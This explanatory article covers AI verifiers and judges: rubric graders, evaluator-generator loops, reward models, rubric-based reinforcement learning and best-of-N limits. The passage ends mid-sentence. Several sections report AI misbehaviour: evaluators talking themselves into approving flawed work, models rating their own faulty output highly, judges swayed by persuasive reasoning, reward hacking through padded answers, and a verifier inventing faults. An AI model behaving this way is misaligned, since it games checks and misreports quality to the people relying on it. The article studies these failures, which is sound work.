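# Steering AI outputs with verifiers and judges, and the role of domain experts in checking them

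## What are AI verifiers and judges, and what do they check?

An AI verifier is a procedure that accepts, rejects or scores the output of an AI system. It may be an ordinary computer program, a model trained for the purpose, or a general language model (the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) following written instructions. Developers use verifiers to measure how good a system is, to choose among several attempts at a task, and to give a system feedback to learn from. People used to do most of this checking. For professional work, the natural checker is a domain expert, someone with training or research experience in the relevant field.

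*Define outcomes*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives an example from finance. A user asks an AI agent, a language model that can operate software and carry out a task in many steps, to build a discounted-cash-flow model of the retailer Costco in a spreadsheet. Such a model estimates what a company is worth today from the cash it is expected to produce in future years. The user also supplies a rubric, a written list of criteria. The revenue projections must use the last five fiscal years of data, the long-run growth rate must not exceed that of the economy, and the key assumptions must be on a separate sheet. A second language model, the grader, then scores the file on each criterion and explains which ones passed. If any failed, the agent revises the file and the grader scores it again, up to a set number of rounds.

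The agent in this case is the generator, the system whose output needs checking. The grader is the verifier, and because it is a language model instructed to grade, it is also an AI judge. The rubric only approximates the goal, a sound valuation of Costco, because a workbook could satisfy every line about sheets and sources and still value the company badly. Some criteria also take more knowledge to check than others. A short program could confirm that all the figures are in one file with labelled sheets, but the rubric also requires growth assumptions to be "reasonable", and two competent analysts may disagree about that. Anthropic advises users to write explicit criteria because vague ones make the grading noisy. It also gives the grader a separate context window (the text a model works from at one time) so that the agent's choices do not influence the verdict.

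### What each kind of verifier has to go on

A program test runs the output and compares what happens with what should happen. For code, this usually means a list of inputs, each with its correct result. The test covers only behaviour on those inputs, so a sorting function that crashes on an empty list will pass if no test includes an empty list. A test could recompute every total in the Costco workbook, but it can't determine whether the company will grow at 3% or 6%.

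A proof checker such as Lean checks fewer kinds of outputs and is far stricter. It takes a theorem and a proof, both in a formal language, and checks whether every step follows from the ones before.

Reward models are trained to read a request and a response and return a score. They learn their standards from examples, often pairs of responses in which people marked the one they preferred. Developers use the scores mainly to train other models.

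An AI judge takes its standards from a prompt instead. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output under evaluation, C is the context the developer supplies (such as a rubric, a reference or examples) and ŷ is the verdict. The judge can use only x, C and what the model retained from training. If nobody gives it Costco's annual reports, it can confirm that the workbook contains five years of revenue, but it must rely on memory to judge whether the figures are right. The survey gives a similar medical example, a report whose stated drug dosage may not match current prescribing information. It adds that such a judge may mark down a valid approach simply because the model does not know it.

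Judge agents are meant to close that gap. Before giving a verdict, they run code, search the web, open files or query a database. Among 34 tool-using judges that You and colleagues classified by hand, code execution and search were the most common tools. The measured advantage of these judges is uneven. You and colleagues compared five judge agents with three reward models that reason in text and use no tools. On RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs with subtle differences in correctness, one agent scored 83.7% against 73.9% for the best tool-free model, but the other four agents scored below all three tool-free models. On *JudgeBench* (2024), which has pairs from mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, a tool-free model scored highest by a narrow margin. Most of the systems compared were small, with around seven or eight billion parameters. The benchmarks also present two finished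 texts side by side, and searching for more evidence may help little in that setting. A judge agent's advantage ought to be larger where the verdict depends on something outside the text, such as whether the agent being judged actually saved a file it reported saving.

### Ways of grading

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three formats for an AI judge: scoring a single answer, comparing two answers, and grading with a reference answer provided. Developers can combine these formats.

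Giving each of a hundred outputs a single score takes a hundred judgements, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. But single scores may miss a small difference between two good answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than comparisons when a developer switches judge models. Reward models also score each response independently, as *JudgeBench* notes, and the response with the higher score is preferred.

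Human graders also compare outputs. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of professional tasks from 44 occupations, experts received a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work to rank. Each comparison took over an hour on average. A comparison identifies the better output, but even that output may be wrong.

A reference answer is one that the judge can treat as correct. Zheng and colleagues tested how much a reference helps GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, presenting each pair of answers in both orders for a total of twenty trials. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20. When the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading, it made this mistake in 6. When GPT-4 solved the problem separately and the researchers put its solution into the grading prompt as a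 reference, the count fell to 3. The sample is tiny, but GPT-4 could already solve at least some of the problems it misgraded, and it made those errors because the answers it was shown had influenced its grading. A reference that the judge writes itself helps only if the judge can solve the problem, so otherwise someone else has to supply the reference.

The last choice is between grading the result and grading the steps. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, labelled a solution correct whenever its final number was correct. Such labels take almost no work once the answers exist, but some solutions reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and these go into the training data labelled as correct. Grading the steps avoids this problem but takes more work, since someone has to read the reasoning. ProcessBench, one of the benchmarks that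 You and colleagues list, has 3,400 mathematical solutions with the earliest error marked in each. The Costco workbook has no correct final figure to compare with today, so a grader can only examine how the agent got there.

### Two error rates and precision

A verifier can go wrong by rejecting a correct output or accepting a wrong one. Suppose a generator produces 100 outputs, of which 60 are correct, and an AI judge sorts them as follows.

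| | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 54 | 20 | 74 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The true acceptance rate is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts (here 54 of 60, or 90%). The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts (20 of 40, or 50%). Precision, which matters most to whoever receives the accepted work, is the share of accepted outputs that are correct (54 of 74, or 73%).

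Precision depends on the generator as well as the judge. If p is the share of outputs that are correct, τ the true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate, then

precision = pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f).

On a harder task, where only 20 of the 100 outputs are correct, the same judge accepts 18 correct outputs and 40 wrong ones. Its precision drops to 31%, even though the judge is as good as before. Precision measured on easy work therefore does not apply to hard work, where people would most like help with checking.

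The rates in the table are close to those of real judges. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On average the judges accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones.

A single overall error rate would hide this imbalance. The judge in the table makes 26 mistakes, but so would a judge that rejected 26 correct outputs and accepted no wrong ones, and everything that second judge accepted would be right. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that check answers to questions about medical images, found an extreme imbalance, with the adjusted odds of a verifier error 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

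The harm from a false rejection depends on whether the system can try again. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) considers systems that keep generating until something passes, where rejecting a correct answer adds time but doesn't affect precision. With only one attempt, the correct answer is lost. Iyengar looked at a software agent's repairs to real code, where 32.5% of single attempts fixed the problem. Filtering those attempts through an AI verifier lowered the figure to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected good repairs and the agent had no second try.

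### Why people expected checking to be easier

Cobbe and colleagues gave a reason for using verifiers that many others share: checking is in general a simpler task than generating. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a 2025 essay, developed the idea. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while a layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. (Whether it stores passwords safely is another matter, and a layperson cannot tell.) Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five conditions make a task verifiable in this sense:

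- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- solutions can be ranked by degree, beyond a bare pass or fail.

Wei cites as evidence the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years. Nearly all of them meet the first four conditions, and AI systems have solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Wei also notes that a benchmark failing those conditions would have struggled to become popular. The list is still useful for sorting tasks. The Costco valuation does poorly on it because analysts disagree about growth rates, a careful review takes much longer than seconds, and a spreadsheet's tidiness is only weak evidence that it is sound.

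Wei notes exceptions to this asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, a competition problem can be graded at a glance, and a good set of tests makes code similarly quick to check. But someone has to write the key or the tests first. In a specialised field, this is usually an expert, whose work can then be used to check many outputs.

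In *GDPval*, experts doing ordinary professional work needed 404 minutes on average to complete a task and 109 minutes, about 27% as long, to review a model's attempt at it. If an expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt falls short, this saves time only when more than about 27% of attempts are good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues' own estimates fit this threshold. They estimate that GPT-4o, whose work beat the human expert's 12.5% of the time, made the expert slower overall, while GPT-5, at 39%, gave a modest gain. They caution that the calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

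Checking an output becomes harder than writing it when the output contains many separate claims with poor support, as a long report often does. A model can write such a report in minutes, but a careful reader has to trace every claim to its source, because the unsupported claims look the same as the sound ones. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), an evaluation of AI-written investment research, found that citations failed to support about 10 to 20% of claims. One report dated the end of a British competition inquiry into Amazon to February 2024, but the government page it cited gave 3 November. Another made a true statement about a company takeover but cited a web page that had never existed, which the evaluators confirmed by searching a web archive.

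Using an AI agent to check outputs does not remove the imbalance between generating and checking. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that having an agent fact-check false news articles from seven models cost between 3 and 169 times as much as generating them. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes the same argument about scientific prose, whose validity takes a lot of work to check, for AI systems as well as for people. Some claims cannot be settled by reading at all. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which takes a sentence to propose and years to test. *The second half of harness design* (2026) cites a project to replicate cancer-biology experiments, in which each replicated paper took 197 weeks and cost about $52,574 on average.

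### From school mathematics to general-purpose judges

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a verifier could improve a language model's results on school mathematics problems. They collected 8,500 problems, now known as GSM8K, and briefly trained a generator on them. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the marks. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions per problem and the system submitted the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. A small verifier also worked well with a large generator, so the researchers suspected that verifiers often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the mathematics thoroughly.

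They also estimated, by rough extrapolation, that a model without a verifier would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) passed 80% with a 1.3-billion-parameter generator. New training data, written by a larger model, raised the generator's score from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding a verifier raised it to 81.5%.

Unlike school mathematics problems, most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. Zheng and colleagues addressed this problem in 2023 with the first systematic study of general language models as judges. They wrote 80 two-part questions on subjects from travel writing to physics, collected answers from six models, and asked both GPT-4 and human raters which answers were better. GPT-4 agreed with the raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another. However, the raters only said which answers they preferred, which may be enough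 to judge a travel post but not an answer to a medical or legal question.

AI judging spread quickly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call it the dominant way to evaluate language models and point to hundreds of documented deployments. According to You et al., developers now also use the verdicts as training rewards and to filter machine-written training data. Mathematicians already check AI-written proofs with Lean, and programmers check AI-written code with tests. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that other documents will come with a checklist for readers, showing that several AI models judged the facts accurate, the logic consistent and the central idea new.

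## How does a judge's verdict steer an agent or a model?

A judge's verdict steers a generator only if a developer connects the two, and developers do this in three ways. They can return the verdict to the agent so that it can revise its work, as with the Costco workbook. They can have the generator make several attempts and use the verdicts to choose which one to submit. They can also convert the verdicts into rewards and train the model on them. Revision and selection affect only one piece of work, but training changes the model itself, so a bad habit that the judge rewards by mistake will carry over into later tasks.

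The simplest way to steer with a verdict is to select among outputs. Cobbe and colleagues generated 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and submitted the one with the highest score. A verdict can also filter outputs. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the writing service Spiral scores each draft against the editorial principles of Spiral's owner and the user's style, and returns only drafts that pass. Selection cannot produce anything better than the best attempt in the batch, and the gain from a larger batch depends on how often the verifier errs. Developers can also train a model on selected work. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers used a judge with a rubric to help choose which runs of a software agent to collect as training examples. The trained agent improved, even though the judge was not at expert level.

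### Revising the work

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineering post about a loop in which one agent builds and another evaluates. Its author began with web page design, where no test can settle whether a page is good. Agents that graded their own pages praised them confidently, even when a person would have found them mediocre. The author therefore split the work between a generator and an evaluator, and gave both of them the same four criteria:

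- design quality, meaning that colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole;
- originality, meaning deliberate choices in place of templates and stock components;
- craft, meaning technical execution such as spacing and contrast;
- functionality, meaning that users can understand the page and complete their tasks.

Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so the author gave more weight to design quality and originality. The author also showed the evaluator examples with detailed scores to align its grading with the author's preferences. In each round, the evaluator navigated the live page in a browser, took screenshots, scored the four criteria and wrote a critique. The generator then either refined the design or started again in a different style. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could take four hours.

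Scores generally rose over the rounds, then levelled off. In one run for a Dutch art museum, the first nine rounds produced a polished but predictable dark page. In the tenth, the generator scrapped it and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors move through using doorways. Later versions tended to be better overall, but the author regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last. In those cases, a loop that returns only its final version would lose the better one.

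The criteria also improved the pages before the evaluator had given any feedback. First-round pages were noticeably better than those Claude made without the criteria in its prompt. The wording had effects the author had not expected. For example, a phrase about the best designs being "museum quality" made the pages look more alike. When the generator can read the rubric, the rubric also works as an instruction, so some of the improvement that seems to come from the feedback loop comes from a better prompt.

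The next version of the method builds complete applications and adds a third agent, a planner, which expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The generator builds one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree on a "contract". They need this step because the planner deliberately leaves technical details open, as a mistake in them would spread through everything built afterwards. When the sprint ends, the evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would and tests its interface and database. It then grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below its threshold, the sprint fails, and the generator receives a detailed account of the faults and tries again.

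To see what this added, the author asked both a single agent and the full system for a tool for making retro video games. The single agent's version looked reasonable, but its games did not respond to the controls. The full system planned 16 features over ten sprints, and the contract for the third sprint alone, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. Its games were playable, although the author got stuck behind a wall too high to jump. The full system also cost more than 20 times as much. The author made only one request, ran each system once, and judged the results of systems he or she had built. The full system also had a planner, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

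In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The author read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that differed from the author's own, and rewrote its instructions to address them. After several rounds, the grading seemed reasonable, though small layout faults and bugs in deeply nested features still got through. The evaluator therefore steered the generator by one person's judgement, which the author had taught it through repeated corrections.

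Whether an evaluator is worth its cost depends on the generator. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, the author dropped the sprints and had the evaluator check the application only after a complete build. The evaluator was now unnecessary for tasks the new model could do reliably alone, but it still caught faults in work at the limit of the model's ability. One such task was building a browser-based music studio, which took about four hours and $124. The evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, a round later, that the record button captured no sound. But Claude cannot hear, so the feedback helped less with making the music sound good.

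### Claude's "outcomes"

Anthropic offers developers a similar loop called "outcomes", the feature in the Costco example. It uses a rubric from the user instead of the negotiated contract. The loop allows three rounds by default, and the user can raise the limit to 20, according to Anthropic's documentation. The grader can pass the work, send it back, or stop the loop if the rubric does not fit the task. If the rounds run out first, the session ends without a pass.

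Anthropic reports that agents succeeded at more tasks with outcomes than with an ordinary prompting loop. The improvement was 10 points in the best case, and it was largest on the hardest tasks. The gain was 8.4% for generating Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations. These figures come from Anthropic's internal tests of its own product. In the announcement, the company does not give sample sizes or explain who or what decided that a task had succeeded.

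In a worked example from *Outcomes*, Anthropic employees Nowicki and Bhat (2026) had an agent write a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars in the United States. The grader's rubric listed seven topics and what would count as covering each. The grader also had to open every cited web page, search it for the quoted words and decide whether they supported the claim.

The first draft met five of the seven requirements. It discussed demand charges, the fees utilities charge for peak power use, without giving a figure. It also cited a news site for the losses of the charging company EVgo, but the rubric required an official filing. The agent added a figure and cited a document from the US securities regulator's website instead. The grader rejected this source too, because it was a press release attached to an EVgo filing and the rubric required an annual or quarterly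 report. On the third pass, the agent cited the annual report and the grader approved the brief. The process took just under 13 minutes.

The final brief still fell short of its rubric in two places. The grader accepted a quotation as support for EVgo's net loss of $126.7 million, but the quotation is only the heading of a financial table and contains no loss figure. The rubric also required the company's most recent report. The grader accepted one for 2024, although the run took place in May 2026, when later quarterly reports should have been available. The grader had a strict rubric and web access, and the run was a success chosen for a tutorial, but "satisfied" still meant only that the grader had found nothing more to object to.

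Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader will approve everything by default. If the rubric only requires a brief to cover demand charges, the grader can pass any brief with a paragraph on the subject, without opening a source. Requiring a dollar figure per kilowatt means the grader has to find one.

### Why the grader does not see the generator's reasoning

The outcomes grader is a fresh copy of the model that wrote the work, with the same tools. It receives the rubric and the finished work but not the writer's reasoning, so the writer "can't talk it into anything", as Nowicki and Bhat explain. The grader sees neither the conversation that produced the work nor the arguments for it, and researchers have tested the effects of these two omissions separately.

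Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models judge their own work differently in the conversation that produced it. They asked models to repair real software and rate their repairs from 0 to 10, then used the software's tests to check which repairs worked. They measured how well the ratings separated working repairs from failed ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The ratings scored 0.99 when the model rated the repair in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so later in the same conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the repair in a single response. For GPT-5, most of the change came from higher ratings for faulty code, which would end a revision loop too early.

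A smaller experiment found less benefit. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Song scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were right. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, well above the 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But it was not statistically significantly better than a single review in the original session, which scored 27.1%. All the scores were low, so a fresh session does not make up for a reviewer that cannot spot the errors.

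Withholding the reasoning behind an answer is different, because a judge could in principle use it to find a mistake. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges assess answers with and without the reasoning. In one test on factual questions, only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B, a small model, approved 57.8% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. The share of incorrect answers it approved rose from about 50% to 86%.

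Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger judge, became stricter on the same answers. Its false acceptance rate fell from about 29% to 8%, but its true acceptance rate also fell, from about 91% to 56%. Its overall accuracy rose, mainly because most of the answers were wrong. When the reasoning came from a stronger generator, DeepSeek-V3.1, all the judges became more likely to approve wrong answers. The case for hiding the reasoning is therefore strong when the judge is weak or the generator is persuasive. In outcomes, the generator and the grader are the same model, so the grader reads reasoning from an equally capable model.

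LangChain's *Grading rubrics*, the documentation for a competing tool, instead describes a grader that reads the transcript of the agent's work, which can show whether the agent really ran a test it claims to have run. The grader has only the transcript to check unless developers give it tools of its own. Anthropic's engineering author also cautions that separating the evaluator from the generator does not by itself remove leniency, since the evaluator is still a language model inclined to be generous to the output of language models. In the author's experience, the main advantage of separation was that a separate evaluator was much easier to make sceptical than a generator was to make self-critical.

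### Turning a verdict into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a number called a reward, and the training program adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. For a mathematics problem with a known result, the reward can be 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other. Medical advice does not have a single answer to match. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, replaced the match with a rubric written for each question. An AI judge marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0), each criterion has a weight w, and the reward is

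r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

This reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. With only one criterion, "the answer matches", it is the same as the reward for the mathematics problem.

One question in their data is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. In training, Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. The table applies those weights to two invented answers. Answer A recommends 150 units but leaves out some of the patient's data, while answer B calculates correctly but recommends the full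 780.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Shows the arithmetic, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Interprets the acid measurement | 0.3 | not met | met |
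| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | met | not met |
| Total weight met | 5.3 in all | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Reward | | 0.81 | 0.38 |

Answer B recommends five times the intended dose and still earns 0.38, because credit for the formula and the patient's data partly offsets the penalty for the dangerous advice. In Anthropic's application builder, by contrast, one score below its threshold fails the whole sprint. A developer who adds up weighted criteria has to decide whether failing any one of them should fail the whole answer.

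What the model learns from a reward of 0.38 depends on its other answers. Gunjal and colleagues had the model write 16 answers to each question and used a method called group relative policy optimization, which compares each reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If the average is 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.15, answer A has an advantage of 1.4 and answer B has −1.5, so training makes A more likely and B less likely. But if most of the other answers were worse and the average was 0.25, the same training step would make B more likely.

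Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, which they describe as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In one comparison, the model scored 23.9% when trained on ratings given without a rubric, and 31.7% when the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer. It scored 35.9% with rubrics that another model had written from reference answers, about the same as with rubrics written by physicians (34.8%). When the other model wrote rubrics without the reference answers, the score was 32.0%, so expert knowledge still mattered even when no expert wrote the criteria.

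GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench tests, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. Training with science rubrics also improved performance on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% relative to training on ratings without a rubric. That improvement is harder to explain in this way because the test has known answers.

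The choice of judge matters too. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) kept the rubrics fixed and trained the same four-billion-parameter model with five different judges. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, and the trained versions scored between 0.296 and 0.339. Switching from the worst judge to the best raised the score about as much as training with the worst judge did. Training on the average of two judges' scores gave a score of 0.307, between the results for the two judges separately. Leaving out the roughly 5% of answers on which those judges disagreed most raised this to 0.347, slightly above the result for the best single judge.

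Training with some judges also made the model's answers much longer. After training with one of them, gpt-oss-120b, 97% of the answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, up from 4% before. In a test that cut answers off at that limit, the trained model scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) calls it reward hacking when a model learns to satisfy its training judge in ways that raise that judge's scores well above a stronger judge's. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a length penalty kept answers short without lowering the score.

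This kind of training can be cheap on a small scale. In a demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost about $12 for a whole run with 402 prompts and an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria per prompt. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825, then declined in the last two of five passes through the data. Large developers appear to use similar methods. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds criteria resembling rubrics in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that companies often document these practices only partly.

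### DeepSeekMath-V2

The rubric experiments used existing models as judges. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek first trained a judge, then trained a generator to satisfy it. The company wanted a model that could write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Rewarding correct final answers was of little use because many theorems have no numerical answer.

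DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems and had one of its earlier models write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. DeepSeek then trained a second model, the verifier, to read a proof, list its faults and predict the expert's score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's, so if it gave 1 to a proof that the expert had scored 0.5, it received 0.5.

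This reward gives full marks to a verifier that scores a flawed proof correctly, even if the faults it lists do not exist. To fix this, the experts also graded the verifier's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues used those grades to train a third model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score with invented reasons received little or no reward. The average quality of the analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. This is direct evidence that the verifier had learned to write analyses the meta-verifier grades highly, but only indirect evidence that the faults it reported were more often real.

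Later evidence from other models confirms the loophole. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of 11 models with experts' analyses of 888 proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1% when its explanation also had to match the expert's.

With the verifier in place, Shao and colleagues trained the generator, using the verifier's score of each proof as the main part of the reward. They had noticed that a generator asked to assess its own proof tended to call it correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore required it to add a self-assessment to each proof, and rewarded that as well:

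reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

The self-assessment score is high when the generator's own score is close to the verifier's and the meta-verifier rates the explanation highly. Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw and scores 0. If the generator rates the proof as perfect, the total reward is 0, but if it reports the flaw and explains it well, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives the maximum reward of 1. Training therefore rewards the generator for reporting a mistake, and rewards it more for fixing the mistake before it answers.

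As the generator improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples to learn to detect them. Experts labelled these at first. Shao and colleagues then automated the labelling by running the verifier many times on each new proof and using the meta-verifier to check every error it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no errors, the proof received 1. Shao and colleagues sent unclear cases to experts or left them out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human labellers entirely. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

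For the hardest problems, the finished system also generated 64 proofs, analyzed each one 64 times, and rewrote the best proofs to address the flaws reported in the analyses. It continued for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematical experts then graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Because people graded these proofs, the results are stronger evidence than HealthBench scores from the judge that had supplied the rewards. However, they cover only competition problems, for which experts can agree on what a valid proof is.

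### What came after DeepSeekMath-V2

Kong and colleagues used a similar design for the verifier that grades proofs in their benchmark. They trained it on about 2,000 expert annotations. Their meta-verifier had a much easier task because it could compare each analysis with the expert's own, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. The experts had mostly annotated difficult proofs that contained errors, and a verifier trained only on those might have learned to reject nearly everything, so the researchers added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' suggestions. The finished verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight times.

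In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA applied the method to the 2026 Olympiad. They largely kept DeepSeek's reward for the generator but dropped the part for self-assessment. They trained one version of their Nemotron model this way and another on 414,890 machine-written examples, more than half of which showed a model checking a proof. During the contest, each version judged every proof eight times. For each problem, the system searched for proofs until all 16 judgements gave one full marks, or until it ran out of rounds or contest time. A final round with 48 judgements per finalist determined which proof to submit. The system scored 30 out of 42 points, one more than the gold medal required.

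Requiring all 16 judgements to be favourable made the panel strict. In a check on 300 difficult proofs, it accepted 1.1% of the incorrect ones but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Moshkov and colleagues tolerated this imbalance because a rejected proof can still be revised, whereas a wrongly accepted one ends the search. When they required only 14 favourable judgements, the share of incorrect proofs the panel accepted rose to 17%.

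A jury of three other AI models, rather than human mathematicians, decided which of the 300 proofs were correct, so the 1.1% would not include errors that both the panel and the jury missed. The competition results suggest that such errors exist. The system's own verifiers and the AI jury both put its total at about 32 points, two more than it received. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave each proof only one point out of seven. The panel had not fully accepted either proof, but both groups of models gave them too much credit. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share.

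## How far can a system be improved against a verifier that makes mistakes?

A verifier's mistakes limit how much a system can improve by using its verdicts. If the system only selects among finished attempts, a developer can calculate that limit from the verifier's false positive and false negative rates. There is no equally simple formula for training the system on the verdicts, and its answers can get worse during training while their scores keep rising.

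### The ceiling on best-of-N

In best-of-N selection, the generator makes N attempts at a task and the system submits one that the verifier favours. Coverage is the probability that at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

which approaches 100% as N grows, even when p is small. A perfect verifier would pick out a correct attempt whenever there was one. Iyengar derived what an imperfect verifier achieves.

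Suppose the verifier accepts correct attempts at the rate τ and wrong ones at the rate f. The system submits one of the accepted attempts at random, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. A single attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. It is accepted, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = a + f(1 − p). The verifier rejects all N attempts with probability (1 − s)ᴺ, and otherwise the system submits something. Whatever it submits is correct with probability a/s, however many other attempts passed. Therefore

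chance of submitting a correct answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1 but don't change a/s, which is the verifier's precision on this task. Success therefore can't exceed that precision.

The table applies the formula to a verifier that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. The generator solves the easy task half the time and the hard task 5% of the time.

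| Attempts | Easy task: coverage | Easy task: correct submission | Hard task: coverage | Hard task: correct submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 94% | 84% | 19% | 15% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 90% | 40% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 32% |

A hundred attempts at the hard task almost always include a correct one, but the verifier accepts, on average, 4.5 correct attempts and 9.5 wrong ones, and the system cannot tell them apart. The first accepted attempt comes after about seven tries on average (1/s), and further attempts do not make that answer any more likely to be right. In simulations on programming-contest problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first accepted attempt succeeded about as often as using the whole budget and cost 5 to 25% less.

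The ceiling can also be written as

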